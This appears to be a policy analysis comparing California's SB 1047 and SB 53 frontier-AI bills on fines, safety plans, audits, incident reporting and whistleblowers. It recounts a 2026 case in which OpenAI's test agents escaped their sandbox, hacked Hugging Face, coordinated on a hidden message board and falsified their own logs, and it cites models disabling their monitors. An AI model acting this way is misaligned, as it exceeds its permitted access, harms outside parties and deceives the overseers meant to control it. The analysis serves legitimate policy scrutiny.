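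It is unclear who wanted the maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had been involved in individual edits, a spokesperson said they could not answer. His communications director said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had also held discussions with the trade group TechNet, and Anthropic had given technical assistance, but none of this shows that any of them asked for the lower fine.

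A small fine may still do some good. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to civilisation, told the newspaper that companies would have no reason to comply without a financial penalty. Her argument is stronger for having a fine than for setting it at $1 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

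### "$20,000 per life"

The San Francisco Public Press calculated that SB 53's maximum penalty for causing a mass-casualty event "pencils out to $20,000 per life". It divided $1 million by 50, the number of people killed or injured in its definition of such an event.

SB 53 penalises large developers for failing to publish required documents, failing to report incidents, making false statements or not following their own safety plans. It has no penalty for causing a mass-casualty event. A developer that met all its duties would owe the state nothing under SB 53 even if its model caused 50 deaths, a number taken from the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Failing to publish a safety plan could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if no one was harmed.

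A developer could have to pay more than $1 million after a disaster. The victims' families could sue for wrongful death, and SB 53 does not limit what they could recover. It is less certain that they would win, particularly if a criminal had used the model.

The figure does show that SB 53's penalty is unrelated to the size of a disaster. With 1,000 victims, the same method gives $1,000 each. SB 1047's penalty did not rise with the number of deaths either. For a first violation with a $200 million model and 50 victims, the method gives $400,000 each, but the state could have added damages under that bill.

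### False statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they are following their safety plans. SB 1047's ban was weaker, covering false or misleading statements about a safety plan only when the statements already violated another state law.

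Wiener's September 2025 amendments to SB 53 added an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and an outside researcher later shows that it can. The exception protects the company if it tested carefully and believed the results. If the company believed the claim after an hour of casual testing, the statement was honest but probably not reasonable. If its own staff had already found the danger and told the executives who approved the announcement, the statement was not made in good faith.

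This is one of the easier concessions to defend. Tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable, and a company that risked a fine for every honest mistake would probably publish less. But the state may need evidence of what the company knew and how it tested, and most of that evidence is in the company's own files.

### California v. OpenAI

In 2026, California sued OpenAI, a frontier developer, under much older laws. The company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. Bonta's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit, which accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

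The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53, but the state could still use SB 53 in its argument, because a breach of another statute can show that a business practice was unlawful.

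Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the state applies these laws. The state treats OpenAI's public assurances about safety as deceptive, and it counts the agents' deceptions, such as using stolen credentials, as fraudulent acts by the company. It also argues that building highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk is unfair. This last claim is close to the duty of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have imposed, but the state has to derive it from a general ban on unfair practices.

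California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay restitution and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press, 2026). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

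The total penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for one violation. If it instead counted 10,000 misled customers, the total would be $50 million.

The case shows that the state can act against a frontier developer without an AI-specific law, and can ask for remedies that SB 53 does not provide. The Unfair Competition Law has no compute or revenue threshold, and a practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if no one intended to deceive. The state could therefore have sued over misleading safety claims before the attack if it had known enough about them.

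It is not yet clear that general law can make developers safer. No court has ruled on the claims, and the suit came about four months after the attack. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The laws do not mention AI, so the court will have to decide what counts as adequate care in testing a model. It would have had to do much the same under SB 1047, but that bill listed factors to consider.

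The facts also suit general law unusually well because OpenAI was running the agents itself, with no customer or criminal between the company and the attack. If a terrorist used a released model, the state or the victims would first have to persuade a court that the developer shared the blame.

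## Safety duties, outside audits and public disclosure

SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe and to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans, but it does not require outside audits.

### What SB 1047 asked of developers

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 imposed some duties before training began. A developer needed cybersecurity that matched the risks, including attacks by skilled and well-funded groups. It also needed to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the finished model and any modified copies under its control. This requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a company could still release a model openly. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether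 it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The developer also had to write its safety and security protocol before training. The bill let developers design their own tests, but the protocol's precautions, taken together, had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care if they worked as intended. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. It had to explain when the developer would shut the model down, and how the tests took into account that people might later fine-tune the model or use it to build another one.

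Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model.

These duties and the ban on unreasonable risk also applied to models that the developer used only internally. A company could have trained and tested a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it could not have used that model to write the company's own software.

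From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had met all these duties. The auditor would also have examined the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report.

The bill also covered companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to record the customer's identity and payment method and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to keep the records for seven years, show them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to cut off the customer's access. These checks could have alerted the state to a large training run that a developer had not disclosed.

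In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment list SB 1047's customer checks and shutdown requirement among the features that drew criticism. SB 53 has neither. Its July 2025 version would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but the signed law omits that duty.

### The developer's own plan

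The signed text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. One is how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company might set one at the point where a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Other topics include the precautions the company takes based on its risk assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models its own staff use.

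The developer must publish the framework on its website, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. It must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts in this report, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

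A developer can publish this report on the day it releases the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. The developer can also include the information in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with new models.

The July text required more than the signed law. A developer had to describe its plan "in specific detail", whereas the signed law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each topic. With each new model, the developer also had to explain why it had decided to release the model and what the limitations of its tests were. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the change in the level of detail in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September. However, the September text added some topics, including how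 a developer uses national and international standards and how it ensures that its staff carry out the plan.

In one respect, SB 53 requires more public disclosure than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep their test results and report the outcome of their risk assessments to the Attorney General, but not to publish either. SB 53 requires large developers to publish at least a summary with every new frontier model.

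### When a promise binds

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for 20 days before release. If the developer releases a model after five days of testing, it has broken the law, and the Attorney General can seek a fine.

If Elm had promised only to consider outside testing, it could lawfully have considered using the biologists and decided against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises this freedom in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

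A judge could reject that extreme case, because the law defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and a statement of inaction might not qualify. But the committee described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks, which suggests that "we don't" might be an acceptable answer. A plan with a few easy tests and modest safeguards would almost certainly be enough.

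ARI, as the group is known, also points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use. But the company's own framework may require it to do so. If Elm has promised to withdraw any model that crosses a certain threshold, it must either withdraw such a model or change the promise.

A developer can change a commitment in its framework fairly easily. Elm can cut its testing period from 20 days to five if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law is unclear on whether Elm may rely on the change before publishing it. If it may, Elm could shorten the tests, release the model, and publish the new framework and justification four weeks later.

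SB 1047 also gave developers 30 days to publish changes but did not require developers to justify them, so SB 53 is stricter on this point. But a developer that weakened its plan under SB 1047 would still have owed reasonable care, while one that does so under SB 53 also reduces what the law requires of it.

In its letter supporting SB 53, which the committee quoted at length, Anthropic argued that without the bill, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. SB 53 makes such cuts more visible but does not forbid them. How far it deters them therefore depends on whether customers, employees, investors or legislators object when a company publishes a weaker plan.

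### Setting rules or gathering evidence

Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew enough about good safety practice for the state to prescribe it. In its 2025 letter, it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That is a harsh description of SB 1047 as passed, which let developers design their own tests and mostly required them to take reasonable care. The shutdown requirement was its clearest technical mandate. But the state could have added more detail later through safety guidance and binding rules for auditors.

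*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the governor's working group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), discusses building codes as an example of detailed rules that work. The codes fix even the height of a stair, yet they have not stopped people from building homes. But reaching that balance took a great deal of trial and error, and AI developers have had only a few years of it. This short history supports Anthropic's case against detailed standards. It is a weaker argument against a general duty of care, which can become more demanding as knowledge improves.

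The sponsors of SB 53 presented disclosure as a way to gain that knowledge. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said in a press release from Encode that the bill would provide the transparency into safety practices that the working group had called for. In a letter quoted in the committee's July analysis, his organisation wrote that SB 53 was meant to gather more evidence about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The bill would require companies to disclose their methods without prescribing which ones to use.

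Singer and Phillips-Robins also see SB 53 as a model for laws that generate evidence. (Singer was one of the two lead writers of the working group's report.) If several companies publish their plans and test results, legislators can compare them and base later rules on the precautions that seem to work. Major developers had much left to disclose. In a 2024 index cited by the working group, they averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them.

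This plan depends on evidence that legislators can compare and trust. The law's findings call for "standardized" reporting, but its requirements standardise only the topics developers must cover. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models. Legislators also need to know whether the published results are accurate and complete, which is a reason to require the outside checks that were dropped from SB 53 in September 2025.

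### Audits in SB 53

The working group recommended a policy of "trust but verify", partly because of the history of the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming quite accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that transparency is not enough without independent checks of what companies claim.

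The history is an imperfect comparison, since tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation even though independent scientists had reached similar conclusions about smoking and the climate. Outside checks may therefore be necessary but not enough. They may matter more for AI, because outsiders can study smokers or the atmosphere without a company's permission but usually cannot examine an unreleased model.

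Outsiders can check an AI developer by testing its models or auditing its conduct. The working group's arguments were mainly about testing. In passages the committee quoted, the group said thousands of people were willing to evaluate models, would bring more varied backgrounds than company staff, and could be free of commercial ties to developers. The group also suggested legal protections ("safe harbors") for outside researchers who test models, but SB 53 does not provide them.

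The committee chose audits of developers' conduct, and its July amendments would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have had access to all material produced to comply with the law and anything else reasonably necessary. Each audit would have had to involve at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in AI model safety. The Attorney General would have received a high-level summary within 30 days.

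These audits would have covered less than SB 1047's. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its own plan, and whether any part of the plan was too vague to check. Elm's auditor could have found that the biologists got five days instead of the promised 20, but if Elm had promised only five, the auditor would have had no reason to object. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, so the audits would have lacked the full commercial independence that the working group valued.

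Commenters on the working group's draft had warned that few organisations could do such work, that agreed standards for evaluating AI systems were lacking, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the systems. The committee replied that a requirement starting in 2030 would give the auditing market time to grow, and that government should help create markets that serve the public. It compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

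The late start largely addressed the concern that there would be too few auditors, but the audit requirement was still removed before the bill passed. The committee did not identify who had objected to the audits.

Large developers must still disclose their approach to using outside evaluators and, with each new model, how much any took part. A developer could lawfully report that none did. The July text would also have required developers to disclose how much access outside evaluators had before release, whether the evaluators were independent, and what limits the company had placed on their work or on what they could reveal. Under the signed law, Elm could probably report that outside experts had assessed its model without mentioning that they had two days and could not publish their findings.

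ARI argues that without audits the state has no systematic way to check compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, which would reveal only fairly egregious violations.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* makes a similar criticism. It rates SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment overall. It rates security, transparency and cooperation "partial", and data stewardship and explainability "absent". It rates the other five "vague", including safety, accountability and governance. According to the analysis, SB 1047 would have scored higher on those three.

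Some of these ratings have little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, SB 53 loses points for having no rules on intellectual property in training data. The analysis also calls the law a mere "disclosure of intentions", which is a little unfair, because developers must publish summaries of results as well as plans and can be fined for breaking their promises. But the complaint about verification is hard to answer, because the state cannot punish a broken promise unless it finds out about it.

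### What the state and the public can see

The table shows who would have received the main safety documents under each text.

| Document | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, 17 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan with redactions | Public | Public | Public |
| Full safety plan | Auditor, and Attorney General on request | Auditor, from 2030 | No one outside the company |
| Risk assessment of a released model | Outcome to Attorney General | Results public | Summary public |
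| Risk assessment of internal use | Outcome to Attorney General | Public | Confidential summary to Office of Emergency Services |
| Audit report | Public with redactions, and in full to Attorney General on request | Summary to Attorney General, from 2030 | No audits |

The largest change between July and September concerned models that companies use internally. A developer may use its newest model for months before releasing it, and some of the most serious risks could arise during that time. Bommasani and colleagues cited experiments in which models tried to disable the systems monitoring them or hid their intentions. They noted that biosecurity rules apply to research inside a laboratory whether or not the laboratory releases anything.

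The July text would have required developers to publish their assessments of these internal risks, on a schedule they set. Under the signed law, they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries, and within the office only staff who need the information may see them.

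Some secrecy is reasonable, because an assessment might describe a weakness that a hacker could exploit, and a company may be franker with a state office than with the public. The trade groups objected even to confidential reports. They called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them.

But the state may not make much use of the summaries on internal use that it receives. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and publish anonymised information about them each year. The law does not require it to do either with the summaries, nor does it give the office a specific power to demand the full assessment behind a worrying one. The provision that lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government does not mention the summaries.

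SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The trade groups instead wanted a general exemption for confidential information, so that companies would not have to justify leaving it out.

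SB 1047 allowed redactions on similar grounds and did not require developers to explain them. But the Attorney General could have requested the full plan at any time and judged whether the redacted parts were trade secrets. SB 53 never gave the Attorney General this power, even in its July version, so supporters lost it through the veto of SB 1047, not in the September negotiations. Under the July version, an auditor would at least have read the full plan, starting in 2030.

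The Attorney General can still try to subpoena the redacted passages during an investigation. That is slower, and a company may resist, as the state says OpenAI did in 2026. The state must also suspect something first, and the evidence that would justify suspicion may be in those passages.

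## Which incidents must be reported, and the 2026 OpenAI case

Without audits, the state relies largely on developers to report their own critical safety incidents. In September 2025, Wiener's amendments narrowed the list of events that qualify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, and the state took the view that OpenAI did not have to report it.

### What counts as an incident

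Under SB 1047's one general test, an event was reportable if it "demonstrably increases" the risk of a critical harm in any of four ways, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own. The event did not have to hurt anyone. SB 53 instead lists four kinds of event, each with its own conditions. The table compares SB 1047 as the California Legislature passed it in 2024, the July 2025 version of SB 53 as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised and amended it, and SB 53 as the Legislature finally passed it.

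| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Yes, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Yes | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Model acting outside human control | Yes, on the same condition | If it causes death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only if it causes "death or bodily injury" |
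| Critical failure of safety controls | Yes, on the same condition | Not a separate category | Not a separate category |
| Model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | Not a separate category | Yes, outside certain evaluations | Only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Deadline for imminent danger | No special deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

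The July text required developers to report any theft of a model's weights or unauthorized access to them, whatever the consequences. The signed law requires them to report a theft only if it leads to at least one death or injury.

SB 53 now requires developers to report a loss of control, which it does not define, only if it kills or injures someone. In the July version of the bill, property damage of any amount was enough. Property damage now counts only as part of a catastrophe, and only if it exceeds $1 billion. If an agent escaped its developer's control and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the loss of control.

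Deception is the only category of reportable incident in the signed law that does not require actual harm. Before September, the bill would have required a developer to report any case in which a model deceived it to get around its controls, unless the deception happened in an evaluation meant to provoke it. The signed law adds a condition about catastrophic risk, which the developer must also assess before it reports.

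The amendments also narrowed the definition of a catastrophe. Under the July text, the damage could come from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so the losses from a long campaign could be added together. The signed law refers only to a single incident. The July text also covered models that assisted in a cyberattack, but the signed law covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

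That wording could exclude attacks in which people and a model work together. At a legislative hearing in August 2026, transcribed by CalMatters, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model to spy on about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. If a similar campaign did $2 billion of damage, the developer could argue that the humans' share of the work was meaningful oversight, so the attack was not a catastrophe under the law.

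In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the restriction to events that "actually result in harm" among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The committee did not say which opponents had asked for the restriction.

There was a case for narrowing the July text somewhat. Read literally, it covered an employee who opened a file of weights without permission, and perhaps a runaway agent that deleted one customer's spreadsheet. Many trivial reports could have made a serious one easy to miss. But SB 1047 had already dealt with this problem by covering only events that raised the risk of critical harm, and the September amendments used a similar test for deception. Wiener could have applied that test to stolen weights and loss of control too.

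### Why a theft matters before anyone is hurt

A thief can copy a model's weights without damaging anything. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model would probably still have some safeguards, but that anyone who fully controlled it could remove them with further training. The developer also could not monitor the thief's use of the copy or cut off access, though it can do both for customers who use the model through its servers.

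Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the newspaper that stolen weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities because the theft makes later injuries possible. Waiting for an injury before reporting the theft therefore defeats much of the purpose of a warning.

Suppose a frontier developer called Fir discovers on 1 March that thieves have copied its newest model. In November, criminals use the copy in an attack that injures several people. SB 1047 would have required a report by 4 March if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The July 2025 text of SB 53 would have required one by 16 March. The signed law requires no report until the attack in November, and then only once Fir finds out that the attackers used its model. With eight months' notice, the state could have warned likely targets or asked federal agencies to look for the thieves.

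### The deadlines

Under SB 1047, developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. SB 53 gives them 15 days from when they discover the incident, which arguably lets them investigate for longer before the 15 days begin. Extra time may make the first report more accurate, but SB 53 also lets developers amend their reports, so they could have corrected mistakes made under a shorter deadline.

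Under SB 53, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee added this deadline in July 2025, and it remained after the September cuts. SB 1047 had no equivalent, so SB 53 can require a faster warning in an emergency.

But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If thieves steal a model's weights and threaten to use them in an attack, the rule does not apply until the theft has killed or injured someone. The same goes for a model that escapes control. Under the July definition, the theft alone would have counted as an incident, so the developer would have had to warn the authorities about the threat within a day.

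Developers file ordinary reports with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential online portal, which the office introduces on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A report gives the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office does not have to review theirs.

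### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models had inferred that the platform might hold the answers to the test.

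The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing by the Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

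Nobody reported any injuries. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the company had found no evidence that the agents had taken OpenAI customers' data or gained broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. Pho (2026) describes their findings in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

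### The state's testimony

Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of the Office of Emergency Services, testified on 10 August. By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Snow called these the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into the systems of companies that had no part in the testing. He said the state's information came from voluntary disclosures, and that existing law had not required the companies to report.

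Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Snow did not give a number. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold".

Snow did not say which parts of the definition he had considered. Bauer-Kahan took the threshold to be 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about cyberattacks. Her concern is reasonable, but she overstates the threshold for loss of control, where one injury would be enough. The committees' background paper was more accurate, listing death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion, but it omitted deception, the category most relevant to the OpenAI case.

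OpenAI did not take a position at the hearing. Lindsay said "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, which might depend on whether a model was pursuing its assigned goal and whether people could contain it. He offered to discuss the legal classification after the company finished its investigation.

### Would each text have covered the attack?

No court has interpreted these definitions. The table is based on a reading of the statutory texts, not an official finding, and assumes that the models met each text's size and cost thresholds.

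| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | No reported theft of OpenAI's weights | No reported theft of OpenAI's weights | No reported theft of OpenAI's weights, and no injury |
| Acting outside human control | Probably | Probably, if the attack damaged property rights | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Failure of controls | Probably | Not a category | Not a category |
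| Deception of the developer | Not a category | Probably | Possibly |
| Actual catastrophe | No | No | No |

Under the signed law, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the deception clause. Falsifying activity logs looks like using deception to defeat a developer's monitoring, but OpenAI could still rely on the exception for evaluations or argue that the deception did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

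SB 53's exception for evaluations appears only in the deception clause. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that undermines the developer's controls or monitoring. This is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exception covers tests in which a researcher challenges a model to trick its monitors. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, and no public account suggests that the company designed it to make agents falsify their logs. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the safeguards switched off encourages a model to defeat any control. That argument is weaker because the agents left the test environment and attacked a company that was not part of the exercise.

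Whether the incident increased catastrophic risk is harder to determine. The law's list of dangerous conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. But they attacked a platform for sharing AI models, not a power grid, and Lindsay said the attack depended on unusual conditions, including reduced safeguards, that do not exist when customers use the models. The law also sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. A developer could compare its model with the previous one, or with what skilled human hackers can already do.

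OpenAI may therefore have had a duty to report under the signed law, despite Snow's testimony. When he testified, METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their report, which came out later that month. But the office had not publicly changed its position when Mission Local asked about the case in September. The uncertainty also matters for incidents that stay secret, because the developer first decides whether an event qualifies, and the state may never learn of those it leaves unreported.

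The July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to report deception even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the falsified logs, unless it could show that the exception for evaluations applied.

The incident might also have been reportable under the property-damage wording. The agents had taken over outside computing resources and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. That plausibly damaged the company's "rights in money or property", although OpenAI could argue that entering a system or copying data does not damage it. The clause set no minimum amount, so even a modest repair bill might have qualified.

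OpenAI could also argue that it had not lost control, because the agents were still pursuing the goal it had set, but that would be hard to reconcile with a four-day attack that another company had to stop. The state also said in its later lawsuit that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents. So the July wording would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident. The September amendments removed one of the two grounds for requiring a report and narrowed the other.

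**SB 1047.** Wiener told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", citing the several ways an event could qualify. Two of them fit well. The agents acted "other than at the request of a user", since OpenAI had asked them to hack within a test and they attacked an outside company. The technical controls that should have contained them also failed seriously. SB 1047 made allowances for evaluations, but only in the duties that applied before a developer used or released a model. The duty to report incidents had no such exception.

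Wiener's claim is less certain on the general condition that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Agents capable of breaking into companies were loose on the internet for several days and might have reached a more dangerous target, so the escape itself arguably raised the risk. But OpenAI could respond that the escape only revealed an existing danger. The signed version of SB 53 is easier to satisfy on this point because the deception only has to demonstrate an increased risk, not cause one.

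In other respects SB 1047 was broader. An incident did not have to involve deception to be reportable, and the bill's financial threshold for critical harm was $500 million, half of SB 53's. Wiener is probably right, though he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he made the claim. He had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law.

### What a report could have changed

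In September a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, because the state does not need a report each time a criminal steals an OpenAI employee's password.

It is a weaker defence of leaving out the Hugging Face attack. Snow had stressed that no human attacker directed the attack, unlike the cyber threats his office usually handled. According to the law's own findings, incident reports should help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. New York's legislature had kept a broader definition, and OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Snow told the hearing that his office was still evaluating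 the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.

A duty to report the attack would not have prevented it, because reporting does not by itself make a developer contain its models. SB 53's deadline would not have brought the news sooner either, since fifteen days from the start of the attack would have ended on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. Bauer-Kahan thought the state would probably learn more from the company's planned public account than from a report under SB 53.

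An earlier report could have been more useful. Snow said OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. If those events had met SB 1047's test, or had involved deception covered by the July 2025 text, the state might have learned of the danger before the agents reached Hugging Face. It could then have questioned OpenAI about its safeguards, although the company might have continued testing.

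A legal duty to report also matters more when a company would rather not disclose an incident. In early September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May attack in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

Disclosure can also help other developers find their own mistakes. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would have encouraged a report about it but could not have required one.

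However, Anthropic was responding to a public announcement. If OpenAI had told only the state, Anthropic might not have known to check its logs, because the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

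## Protection for employees who report dangers

A developer's own staff may be the only people who can tell the state that the company has broken its safety plan or hidden an incident. A whistleblower law forbids the employer to retaliate against them, for example by firing or demoting them. Wiener's September 2025 amendments to SB 53 narrowed both the group of people the bill protects and the dangers they may report.

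### What California already protected

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. They may tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate about anything they have "reasonable cause to believe" is illegal, even if they turn out to be wrong. *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from California State University, Dominguez Hills, explains that employees may also report working conditions that endanger staff.

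LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, identifies two gaps in the general whistleblower law that matter for AI. The law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangers. It also protects only reports of illegal conduct. Before SB 53, few laws required developers to manage catastrophic risk in particular ways, so a company could release a dangerous model without breaking the law.

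An employee fired for warning about such a model might still have been able to sue for wrongful discharge, which California's courts allow when a firing violates public policy. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that this already gives AI employees significant rights. But employees deciding whether to risk their jobs may find it hard to predict how a court would apply such a general rule.

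### Who is covered

SB 1047 as passed would have protected all of a developer's employees and its corporate officers. It would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. Wiener had narrowed the provisions on contractors in August 2024, after Anthropic asked him to.

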